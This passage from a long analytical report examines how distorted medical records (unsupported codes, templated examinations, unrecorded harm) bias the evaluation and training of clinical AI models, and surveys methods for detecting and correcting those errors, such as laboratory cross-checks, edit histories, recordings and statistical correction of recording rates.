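The nearest real counterpart to the example of Models A and B is a test at a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, gave ten models from 2025 the notes, test results and scans of the hospital's patients. For 300 cases, two specialists reviewed the same material and agreed on a diagnosis. Three AI models then compared the diagnoses from the ward's records and from the ten models with the specialists' answers, scoring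 each from 1 to 5. All ten models scored higher than the ward. If the ward's diagnoses had been the reference standard, the ward would have had a perfect score, and the models would have been marked wrong whenever they correctly disagreed with it.

The researchers then chose 20 cases in which the models disagreed most with the specialists, and the most senior specialists judged those cases again. The table shows some of the scores.

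| | 300 cases, scored against the specialists | 20 disputed cases, scored against the senior specialists |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.35 | 3.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.24 | 2.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.92 | 2.97 |
| Grok 4.1 | 2.93 | 2.48 |
| First specialists | (reference standard) | 2.57 |
| Ward diagnosis | 2.50 | 2.25 |

Nine of the ten models scored higher than the first specialists, whose answers counted as correct in the main test. GPT-5.1 stayed first, but Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from second to seventh, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from eighth to fifth.

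These changes in rank are weak evidence, because the two columns cover different numbers of cases and only 20 cases separate the models in the second. The researchers also picked the cases where the first specialists were most likely to be wrong, so the result doesn't show that the models are better than specialists in general. The senior specialists also saw the models' diagnoses before deciding, which may have swayed them. The result does show that a model's apparent errors can be errors in the reference standard, even one produced by two specialists.

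*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) provides better evidence about rankings. Researchers usually reduce several experts' opinions to a single correct answer, so a case on which three of five experts agreed counts the same as a unanimous one. This hides disagreements like the one between the two coding teams. The paper reports that the top-ranked model often changes when scores account for disagreement, and it recommends that benchmark creators publish every expert's answer.

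The choice of judge also matters. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists and AI models compared the same pairs of answers to clinicians' questions. The ratings of a panel of AI judges had an average correlation of −0.067 with the specialists' ratings, which is close to zero. GPT-5.5 strongly preferred its own answers. In Johannesburg, by contrast, the AI judges agreed with the specialists better than a second group of human experts did. Those judges had an easier task, because they were given the specialists' diagnosis and only had to decide how closely another diagnosis matched it.

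### When the panel reads the same chart

Expert review is limited as a check on records because the experts usually read the same record as the model. Bassett and colleagues gave the models and the specialists the same file for each patient, and the consultation cases that Wu and colleagues used contain only what was in the electronic record. A panel can overrule a code that the notes do not support, but it cannot tell whether anyone performed an examination that the note describes as normal.

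A record of an examination that nobody performed can make a model look better than it is. Suppose 10 of 100 patients with chest pain have a blood clot in the lungs, for which a swollen leg is a warning sign. In four of the ten, a template recorded a normal leg examination that nobody performed. If that entry leads both the model and the panel whose diagnoses it is scored against to rule out a clot, and both are right about everyone else, the model scores 100% but has found only six of the ten clots. A panel's random mistakes tend to lower a good model's score, but the score rises when the model makes the same mistakes.

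The objection has less force when the panel can examine evidence that does not depend on the note's author. The Johannesburg specialists had the scans and laboratory results as well as the radiologists' reports. Even so, an accident in that study showed how much the models relied on clinicians' prose. The researchers had first supplied the radiology reports as images too small to read. When they repeated the test with readable reports, six of the seven models compared scored 0.09 to 0.37 points higher on the five-point scale, although the models had received the scans both times.

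Case selection can hide the problem further. Bassett and colleagues excluded patients whose files lacked a history, an examination or an essential test, such as a brain scan for a suspected stroke. The exclusion is reasonable because a specialist can't reach a sound diagnosis without this information, but it means the scores may not apply to patients with the poorest records.

A panel that reads only the chart may be good enough to grade a model, depending on what the model is for. A specialist who answers an electronic consultation also has only the record, so a panel with the same information can fairly judge a model's advice. Chart review is not enough for a hospital that wants to count the patients it has harmed, because even a perfect panel will miss harm that left no trace in the chart and would mark a model wrong for identifying it.

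## Detecting and correcting distorted records

Experts who read the same chart as a model can't tell what the chart's author left out or made up. Detecting distortion requires comparing the entry with evidence its author did not write, such as a laboratory result, the time of an edit or a recording of the visit. If a hospital knows roughly how often its entries are wrong, developers can correct the labels or the model. Hospitals and governments can also change the incentives behind inaccurate entries, but this improves only future records.

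### Diagnoses without the matching tests or treatment

A real illness usually leaves several traces in a record. An analyst can list the tests and treatments that normally accompany a diagnosis and count the patients who have the code but none of those tests or treatments, as the insurers' researchers did with transfusions for anaemia after childbirth. This catches unsupported codes for conditions that hospitals normally test for or treat, but it can't check a diagnosis that calls for neither.

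Chronic kidney disease is well suited to comparing diagnosis codes with test results because doctors diagnose it largely from laboratory tests. *A retrospective multi-site examination of chronic kidney disease using longitudinal laboratory results* made this comparison at three institutions. The share of patients who had a code but no supporting result in the institution's own system was 11% at one, 18% at another and 49% at the third. Many patients at the third institution may have received their diagnosis elsewhere and come only for other care, and outside laboratories may have done some of the tests, so false coding is probably not the reason. A developer who deleted every unsupported code would probably lose many correct diagnoses there.

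The same comparison finds missing codes. Among patients whose results showed kidney disease but who had no code for it, 58% to 71% were in stage 3A, the mildest of the three stages counted. Doctors may be less likely to code mild disease, but these percentages alone don't prove that, because mild disease is also more common.

### Jumps at payment thresholds

Some payments depend on whether a number is above or below a cut-off. Suppose an insurer pays more for newborns who weigh less than 1,500 grams. Roughly equal numbers of babies should weigh just under and just over the cut-off. If hospitals record 300 babies in the 50 grams below it and 200 in the 50 grams above it, staff have probably shifted about 50 weights downwards. Rounding can also cause a difference like this, so an analyst should check whether one appears at 1,400 and 1,600 grams, where no payment changes. The method estimates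 how many entries are wrong, which is enough to correct a rate, but it can't correct individual patients' labels because it doesn't identify the wrong entries.

Most diagnoses have no such scale, so economists look for jumps in a code's use when its payment changes, as Gowrisankaran and colleagues did with Medicare's top payment category. A jump shows that payment affects coding, but not whether the extra codes are false.

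Analysts could test time limits in a similar way. A cluster of infections recorded shortly before the 48-hour limit for counting them as present on admission would be suspicious. This would require the hour of each test, which insurance claims do not include.

### Edit histories and timestamps

A hospital can search the audit trail for entries rewritten long after a visit. This would catch the doctor who removed a baby's fever from two charts after a third visit revealed meningitis, but not one who recorded a false examination during the visit.

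Most late changes are legitimate, because doctors finish notes in the evening or add results as they arrive. Suppose staff falsified 100 of a million notes by editing them later, and a search for late edits flags 90 of these and 5% of the honest notes. Fewer than one in 500 flagged notes would be falsified. Searching only for edits made after a complaint or a lawyer's request for the chart would produce fewer false alarms. Lawsuits show that edit histories can reveal falsification in individual charts, but they don't establish the error rate of a search across a whole hospital.

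Developers can use the edit history to train a model on each note as it stood at the time the model would have made its prediction, without having to judge whether any edit was dishonest. This keeps later alterations out of the training data, including facts that staff added once they knew the outcome.

Timestamps could also show how carefully clinicians check AI drafts. Shryock (2026), in *Your AI scribe is saving you time*, reports that lawyers and others increasingly regard a doctor's one-click statement that she has reviewed a note as weak evidence of a review. At the University of California, San Francisco, where about 70% of physicians use an AI scribe, no technical check confirms that a doctor has read a note before signing it. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine there, doubts that a doctor who has seen 49 perfect drafts will read the fiftieth attentively. A developer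 could give less weight to drafts that doctors signed within seconds, but a quick signature may also mean the draft was short and correct.

### Copied and templated text

Software can detect copied text much more reliably than false text. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE, a tool that detects copied text in clinical notes. Epic's database stores which templates and earlier notes a clinician drew on, but not which words came from them, so TRACE compares each note with its listed sources. It finds the longest passage they share, repeats the search in the remaining text, and ignores matches of fewer than 50 characters. It then deletes template text and keeps only the first copy of each repeated passage.

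For notes without source data, such as those in MIMIC-III, TRACE counts repetitions instead. It treats a sentence or paragraph as template text if it appears in the records of more than five patients, and as copied if it appears more than once in the same patient's record.

Two physicians, who did not know how the samples had been chosen, reviewed text that TRACE had marked as template text and attributed only 0.3% to 6.6% of it to the note's author. In another check of 100 notes, the tool found 86% of the template text that human reviewers had marked. Cahoon and colleagues did not test how well it detects copied text because no reliable reference exists. A copied passage can be a single word, and two notes can share a phrase by chance.

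TRACE removed 47.3% of the text from the records of 1,000 randomly sampled Stanford patients. Models then extracted facts and predicted outcomes about as well as before, with F1 scores changing by less than two points out of 100. This doesn't show that the remaining text is true.

TRACE also has no specific method for detecting physical examination templates with editable checkboxes, where false entries are especially common. It catches some of them when they match a stored template or recur often enough, but an examination that a doctor ticked and never performed may stay in the training data. When TRACE does remove a templated examination, it removes genuine findings along with false ones.

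Simpler methods compare sentences within a hospital stay. *CARE* (2026), a paper on checking AI summaries, counted two sentences as duplicates if they shared at least 80% of their distinct words. By this rule, 19.9% of sentences repeated an earlier one from the same stay, and 484 of 500 stays contained at least one repeat. Removing duplicates would stop a model from treating one doctor's copied remark as several separate observations, but the remaining copy could still be wrong.

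Hospitals can also limit copying when clinicians write notes. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) cites research that linked limits on copying and pasting to better inpatient care. Hospitals that set such limits may differ in other ways, so the link does not prove that the limits improved care.

### Spot checks against recordings

The most direct way to check records for distortion is to compare a random sample of notes with recordings of the visits. Berdahl and colleagues showed that this works on a small scale, and AI scribes could make it routine wherever hospitals keep the audio.

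A random sample of 100 entries is enough for a hospital to distinguish a section doctors write carefully from one they fill with a template. If recordings don't support 40 of the 100 entries, the 95% confidence interval for the unsupported share is about 30% to 50%. The hospital should sample separately by part of the note and reason for the visit, because the emergency residents' false entries were mostly about parts of the body unrelated to the complaint.

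Reviewers must also agree beforehand on what counts as an error, because the error rate depends heavily on that definition. To check recorded examinations, they need video or an observer.

### A fidelity score for each code

Stummer proposes attaching a coding fidelity score to every code as it enters a training dataset. The score, from 0 to 1, estimates the probability that a code reflects the patient's condition rather than administrative convenience. Software would calculate it from how common the condition is among similar people, whether the patient's other codes support it, and how the institution has coded in the past. The software would keep all the records, and developers could give low-scoring codes less weight in training.

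Stummer knows of no system that scores codes for billing pressure in this way, and the proposal is untested. Stummer also warns that the score could seem more precise than it is. A more serious problem is that a score based on what is usual will tend to be low for unusual patients. A 32-year-old woman with a heart attack and no earlier heart disease could get a low score even if her diagnosis is certain, and a model that gave her record less weight would learn less about the patients whom doctors already overlook. The expected rates would also have to come from a source other than distorted codes.

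Germaine and colleagues could run a first test with the data they collected in Dublin. They know which gestational diabetes codes the laboratory-based list supported, so they could check whether the unsupported codes receive lower scores than the supported ones.

### Solving for the true risk

If a hospital knows *s* and *f*, it can calculate the true risk by rearranging the recorded-risk formula. Since *q = f + (s − f)p*, subtracting *f* and dividing by *s − f* gives

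*p = (q − f)/(s − f)*

In the two-ward example, ward B has harm recorded for 4% of patients, and its recording rate is 0.2. If *f* is zero, the true rate of harm is 0.04/0.2, or 20%.

In practice, the hospital has to estimate *s*. Suppose reviewers independently find 100 harmed patients in each ward and check how many of those harms were recorded. The table shows the 95% range for *s* and the resulting range for true harm.

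| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded harm | 8% | 4% |
| Harms found by reviewers that were on record | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Range for *s* | 0.72 to 0.88 | 0.12 to 0.28 |
| Range for true harm | 9% to 11% | 14% to 33% |

The correction is least precise where staff record the least, because it divides by the share of harms they record, and dividing by a small number magnifies any error in it. The same amount of checking therefore gives a much less precise estimate for ward B than for ward A. With 400 independently found harms, the range for ward B would narrow to about 17% to 25%. At a true rate of 20%, reviewers would have to read about 2,000 charts to find that many. These ranges treat the recorded 4% as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger.

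Small errors in *f* also matter when the recorded rate is low. If 1% of unharmed patients in ward B had harm recorded by mistake, the formula would give (0.04 − 0.01)/(0.2 − 0.01), or about 16% instead of 20%.

The estimate of *s* also depends on reviewers finding all the harm. If they only read charts, they miss harm that the charts don't record. Suppose another 100 patients in ward B suffered harm that appears neither in the chart nor in the codes. Then *s* is 20 out of 200, or 0.1, and the true rate is 40%. Reviewers can't detect this from charts alone, which is one reason to interview patients as well.

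### Why each group needs its own recording rate

To save money, a hospital might estimate one recording rate for both wards. Staff recorded 120 of the 300 harms across the two wards, so the overall *s* is 0.4. Dividing each ward's recorded rate by 0.4 gives estimates of 20% for ward A and 10% for ward B, when the true rates are 10% and 20%. Dividing both recorded rates by the same number can't change which is larger, so the hospital would still send its safety team to the wrong ward.

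Guerdan and colleagues' re-analysis of the algorithm that selected patients for extra care shows that label error rates can differ between groups. In the whole population, 62% of patients with high medical need and 37% of those without it had a positive label. Among enrolled patients, the rates were 87% and 64%. If 30% of a group of enrolled patients truly had high medical need, about 71% of the group would have a positive label. Correcting that figure with the whole-population rates gives an impossible true rate of 136%, while the enrolled-patient rates give the correct 30%.

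Hospitals may have to estimate the recording rate *s* separately for narrow groups, such as each combination of ward and type of harm. They report falls far more reliably than catheter infections, so a single rate for all harm would overestimate falls and underestimate catheter infections. But estimating *s* precisely for 20 such groups could take thousands of chart reviews.

### Correcting the model during training

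The formula can also correct a model's predictions for individual patients, but errors become more obvious. If a model predicts a recorded risk of 30% for a patient in ward B, the formula gives a true risk of 150%. Either the prediction is too high or this patient's chance of having harm recorded is well above 0.2.

Guerdan and colleagues build the correction into training instead. A model learns by reducing a penalty for wrong predictions, and their method changes the penalty so that, on average, it equals the penalty under true labels. With *s* at 0.2 and *f* at zero, each recorded harm counts as five harmed patients minus four unharmed ones. Ward B's 40 recorded harms and 960 other patients then have the same effect as 200 harmed and 800 unharmed patients, which are the true numbers. But the model still has only 40 recorded harms to learn from, and if those patients are not typical of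 the 200, it will learn the wrong warning signs.

The method also accounts for the effect of treatment on outcomes and on how staff record them. It uses separate error rates for treated and untreated patients, and gives more weight to patients who received a treatment that was unusual for patients like them. Guerdan and colleagues tested it on partly simulated data from randomised trials in health care and employment. It worked, and was much more reliable than models that corrected only for label errors or only for treatment effects.

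The method can also estimate *s* and *f* without any chart review. If some patients certainly did not have the event, the lowest recorded risk equals *f*. If some certainly did, the highest recorded risk equals *s*. The estimate of *s* is wrong when no patient is certain to have the event. Suppose *f* is 0, the true *s* is 0.4, and the patients at highest risk have a 50% chance of harm. Their recorded risk is 20%, so the method would set *s* at 0.2 and double everyone's estimated risk. The method also assumes that error rates are the same for all patients who received the same treatment, which would not be true of the two wards.

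### Hand-checked samples

Independent reviewers can estimate *s*, the share of harmed patients whose harm is recorded, and *f*, the share of unharmed patients with harm on record, by checking a sample of charts that includes patients with no recorded harm. Suppose 400 of a hospital's 10,000 patients have harm on record. Reviewers read 200 of those charts and confirm the harm in 190. They also read 400 charts from the other 9,600 patients and find harm in 60, or 15%. Applied to all 10,000 patients, these rates give 380 recorded harms and 1,440 unrecorded ones. The true rate of harm is therefore about 18%, *s* is 0.21 and *f* is 0.002. With a sample of 600 charts, the estimated range for the true rate is roughly 15% to 22%.

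If the reviewers had read only the 200 charts with recorded harm, they would have found that 95% of the entries were right but learned nothing about the 1,440 missing ones. Graham and colleagues' check of their fall-finding software had the same limit.

Developers can also use hand-checked cases to fine-tune or test a model. Ye and colleagues found an improvement after correcting risk-score labels, which shows that this approach can help when many labels are wrong. Hand-checking works less well when reviewers disagree, as the two Swedish teams did, and it does not catch false statements that the chart makes believable.

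### Labels that leave less room for discretion

Another approach is to choose a label that the people writing the record can't easily influence. In their test of TRACE, Cahoon and colleagues defined heavy bleeding after childbirth as at least 1,000 millilitres of measured blood loss within 24 hours, rather than relying on a diagnosis code. That measurement doesn't depend on whether a coder was looking for complications. But for some births, the record had no measurement or listed a loss of zero, so the researchers used blood transfusion instead, which depends on a doctor's decision.

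| Label | Advantage | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Staff have little choice about recording it | Hospitals may not learn of deaths after discharge, and most harm is not fatal |
| Laboratory value | The result does not depend on how a doctor words a note | It exists only if someone ordered the test, and results from outside laboratories may be missing |
| Scan | Anyone can read the image again | Only some patients have one, and a label taken from the written report keeps the report's hedging |

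More reliable labels often cover fewer patients, and these patients are not typical. A hospital could fix this for cheap, safe tests by giving them to a random sample of patients, whether or not a doctor suspects anything. It could not do the same with catheter examinations of the heart, which are invasive and can cause kidney failure or stroke.

### Later events that expose missed diagnoses

For patients who were never tested, a later event can reveal what the doctor missed. Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied heart attack testing in 246,265 emergency visits to one hospital between 2010 and 2015. They trained a model on two-thirds of the data to predict test results, using only information available when the doctor decided whether to test. In the remaining third, they looked at patients whom the model rated as high-risk but whom doctors had not tested. Over the next 30 days, these patients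 had major cardiac events at rates well above the level at which clinical guidelines recommend testing, and a third of those events led to death.

The model may still have been wrong about some patients, because the doctor may have seen something that was not in the data. The researchers checked this by adding electrical tracings of the heart (ECGs), which were available for some patients. The tracings lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of these patients, and for all of the untested patients whom the model had placed at highest risk. If a developer had used the model's original predictions as labels for untested patients, the labels would have overstated how many had heart attacks. The later events are better evidence because they do not depend on the model.

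A second test relied on chance differences in which staff a patient saw, since staff vary by time of arrival and some test more readily than others. Among patients whom the model rated as high-risk, those who arrived during the shifts that tested most were 2.5 percentage points less likely to die over the following year, a relative reduction of 32%. Patients in general did not benefit significantly from arriving on those shifts. This supports the view that doctors were missing real heart attacks and not just declining to test patients who could not benefit.

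In the paper's theoretical model, patients without a blocked artery have later cardiac events at a background rate, and an untreated blockage raises that rate. The share of untested patients with a blockage can therefore be estimated with a formula similar to the one for recorded risk. If 10% of a group of untested patients have an event, the background rate is 2%, and an untreated blockage adds 40 percentage points, then the share with a blockage is (10 − 2)/40, or 20%. Mullainathan and Obermeyer did not estimate missed cases this way, but later events could be used to correct a group's rate, although individual patients' labels would remain uncertain.

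The method works only when a serious event soon follows the missed diagnosis and is recorded in the data. It suits heart attacks and strokes, but not a skipped ear examination or a mild drug reaction that goes away unnoticed. The size of the problem is also uncertain. Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimated that the number of untested patients who should have been tested was between 15.6% and 99.5% of the number tested, depending on the policy they simulated.

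### Legal protection and compensation

Clinicians might record more errors if doing so carried less risk. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, US hospitals can send error reports to patient safety organisations in confidence, and the law generally keeps these reports out of court. It does not protect the medical record, so a nurse who reports a double dose still has a reason to leave it out of the note. Confidentiality encourages staff to report errors, but it may also prevent developers from using the reports as labels.

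Legal protection addresses only part of the problem. In both of the inspector general's studies, the most common explanation for unreported harm was that staff did not consider it reportable. Training staff to recognise harm, or searching charts for it automatically, would address this more directly than a change in the law.

Some hospitals go further and tell patients about harm, apologise, and offer compensation when the care was at fault. The University of Michigan's health system runs the best-known American programme. A drop in lawsuits would be a success for the hospital, but it would not show that notes had become more accurate. None of the large studies that counted unreported harm compared institutions with and without these programmes, or with and without stronger legal protection, so they don't estimate the effect of either on *s*.

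Evidence from New Zealand and Denmark suggests that fewer lawsuits would not end defensive writing. New Zealand has compensated injured patients through a public no-fault scheme since the 1970s, and they generally can't sue for those injuries. Yet the midwife who described writing at length to cover herself worked there. Denmark also compensates injured patients without a lawsuit, and family doctors there complained about documentation too. Clinicians in both countries still face complaints, discipline or quality checks. A few interviews are not enough to tell whether they write less defensively than American clinicians, but lawsuits are clearly not the only cause.

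### Payment that depends less on the note

Medicare stopped counting the history and examination towards the price of an office visit in 2021, but notes barely changed in the first four months. Cahoon and colleagues cite an analysis of outpatient doctors which found that notes got shorter mainly when they contained less copied and templated text. A hospital that wants shorter notes after a payment reform should therefore probably delete its old templates too.

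Medicare has also changed which diagnoses count towards payments to private plans. Insurers search members' charts for diagnoses and send them to Medicare in what CMS calls chart review records. Some of these records are "unlinked", meaning the insurer does not connect the diagnosis to a particular visit. In April 2026, CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* confirmed that diagnoses from unlinked records will no longer raise a plan's payments, except for members who switch to another insurer. Diagnoses from audio-only visits will not count either.

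The rules apply to care provided in 2026 but take effect in stages. According to CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Risk Adjustment Implementation Information* (2026), a July memo to insurers, payments from January to June 2027 will still reflect the excluded diagnoses. CMS will leave them out when it recalculates risk scores in mid-2027, and will then adjust the earlier payments. If at least one eligible service on a claim was not audio-only, all the diagnoses on that claim still count. PACE plans, which serve frail older people, are exempt from the rule on unlinked records.

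CMS expects that excluding unlinked records will lower average payments by 1.53%, and that excluding audio-only visits will have no effect on average. It also expects risk scores to rise by 2.50% in 2027 because of the underlying trend in coding, which would more than offset the cut. No data yet show how the rules affect what doctors and insurers record. Insurers may respond by linking more of their chart reviews to visits.

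Plans can still submit the excluded diagnoses, so they will remain in the data. In its reports to insurers, CMS will use a new code to mark diagnoses it rejects because they come from unlinked records. A developer who trains a model on an insurer's data could use the code to remove these diagnoses or to test whether they are less reliable than others.

CMS did not adopt another proposed change, an update to the model that turns diagnoses into payments. It will keep the current version, built from the 2018 diagnoses and 2019 costs of patients in traditional Medicare. This prediction model also has distorted inputs. Doctors in traditional Medicare have less reason to list every condition, so a diagnosis there may indicate a sicker patient than the same diagnosis in a private plan. The update would have used newer data from traditional Medicare, so it would not have removed this difference.

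CMS also checks diagnoses afterwards by auditing private plans. Reviewers compare the diagnoses an insurer submitted with members' medical records, and CMS can reclaim payments for unsupported ones (CMS, *RADV Audits*). On 16 November 2026, CMS proposed changes to these audits that it estimates could recover about $9 billion per payment year on average, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and CMS has not made a final decision. The proposal would also require private plans to report providers they suspect of fraud (Vaidya, *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud*, 2026).

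Audits like these should reduce the number of codes without support in the notes, which lowers *f* in claims data. But they check codes only against the notes, so a doctor who adds a sentence to justify a diagnosis will pass whether or not the patient has the condition. Stricter audits may therefore encourage doctors to write more for auditors. Checking a sample of the audited diagnoses against laboratory results or recordings would reduce that incentive.

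### When the recording becomes evidence

Recordings are the best available check on notes, but they could also become evidence against the doctor. Shryock describes a hypothetical malpractice case in which an AI-drafted note contains a detail nobody discussed during the visit. The doctor who signed the note, not the software company, would nearly always be liable. If the audio still existed, the patient's lawyer could use it to show that the note was wrong, or the doctor could use it to prove she gave a warning the note omitted.

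Healthcare Dive reports no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes yet, though a physician-lawyer it interviewed cautions that such cases can take a long time to become visible. The lawsuits filed so far concern consent. Shryock reports that three California health systems (Sharp HealthCare, Sutter Health and MemorialCare) face proposed class actions from patients who say an AI scribe recorded their visits without permission.

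If doctors expect a court to hear recordings of their visits, they may start speaking defensively. A doctor could recite a dozen warning signs for the microphone, as she now pastes them into a note, and stop wondering aloud whether a symptom might be cancer. She could also say "lungs clear" without having listened to them. A spot check would then find that the note matched the recording, although both were misleading. Patients might also say less, for example about drug use.

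Some clinicians said they wrote less candidly once patients could read their notes, which is the closest evidence on whether keeping audio of visits would change how doctors talk. Speech may change less than writing, because a doctor has to respond to the patient and has little time to edit. To measure the effect on speech, researchers could randomly assign doctors to keep or delete their audio and compare how they talk, perhaps with a third group whose visits an observer attends without recording.

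Hospitals that delete the audio once the doctor signs the note reduce the legal risk, but they also destroy the evidence needed to measure *s* and *f*. As a compromise, they could keep a small random sample of recordings, with patients' consent, and use it only to check the accuracy of notes. A clinic with 100,000 visits a year that kept 1% would have 1,000 recordings to compare with its notes. This would require a legal guarantee that the sample could not be used in lawsuits, and harmed patients might reasonably object to losing the best evidence of what happened.
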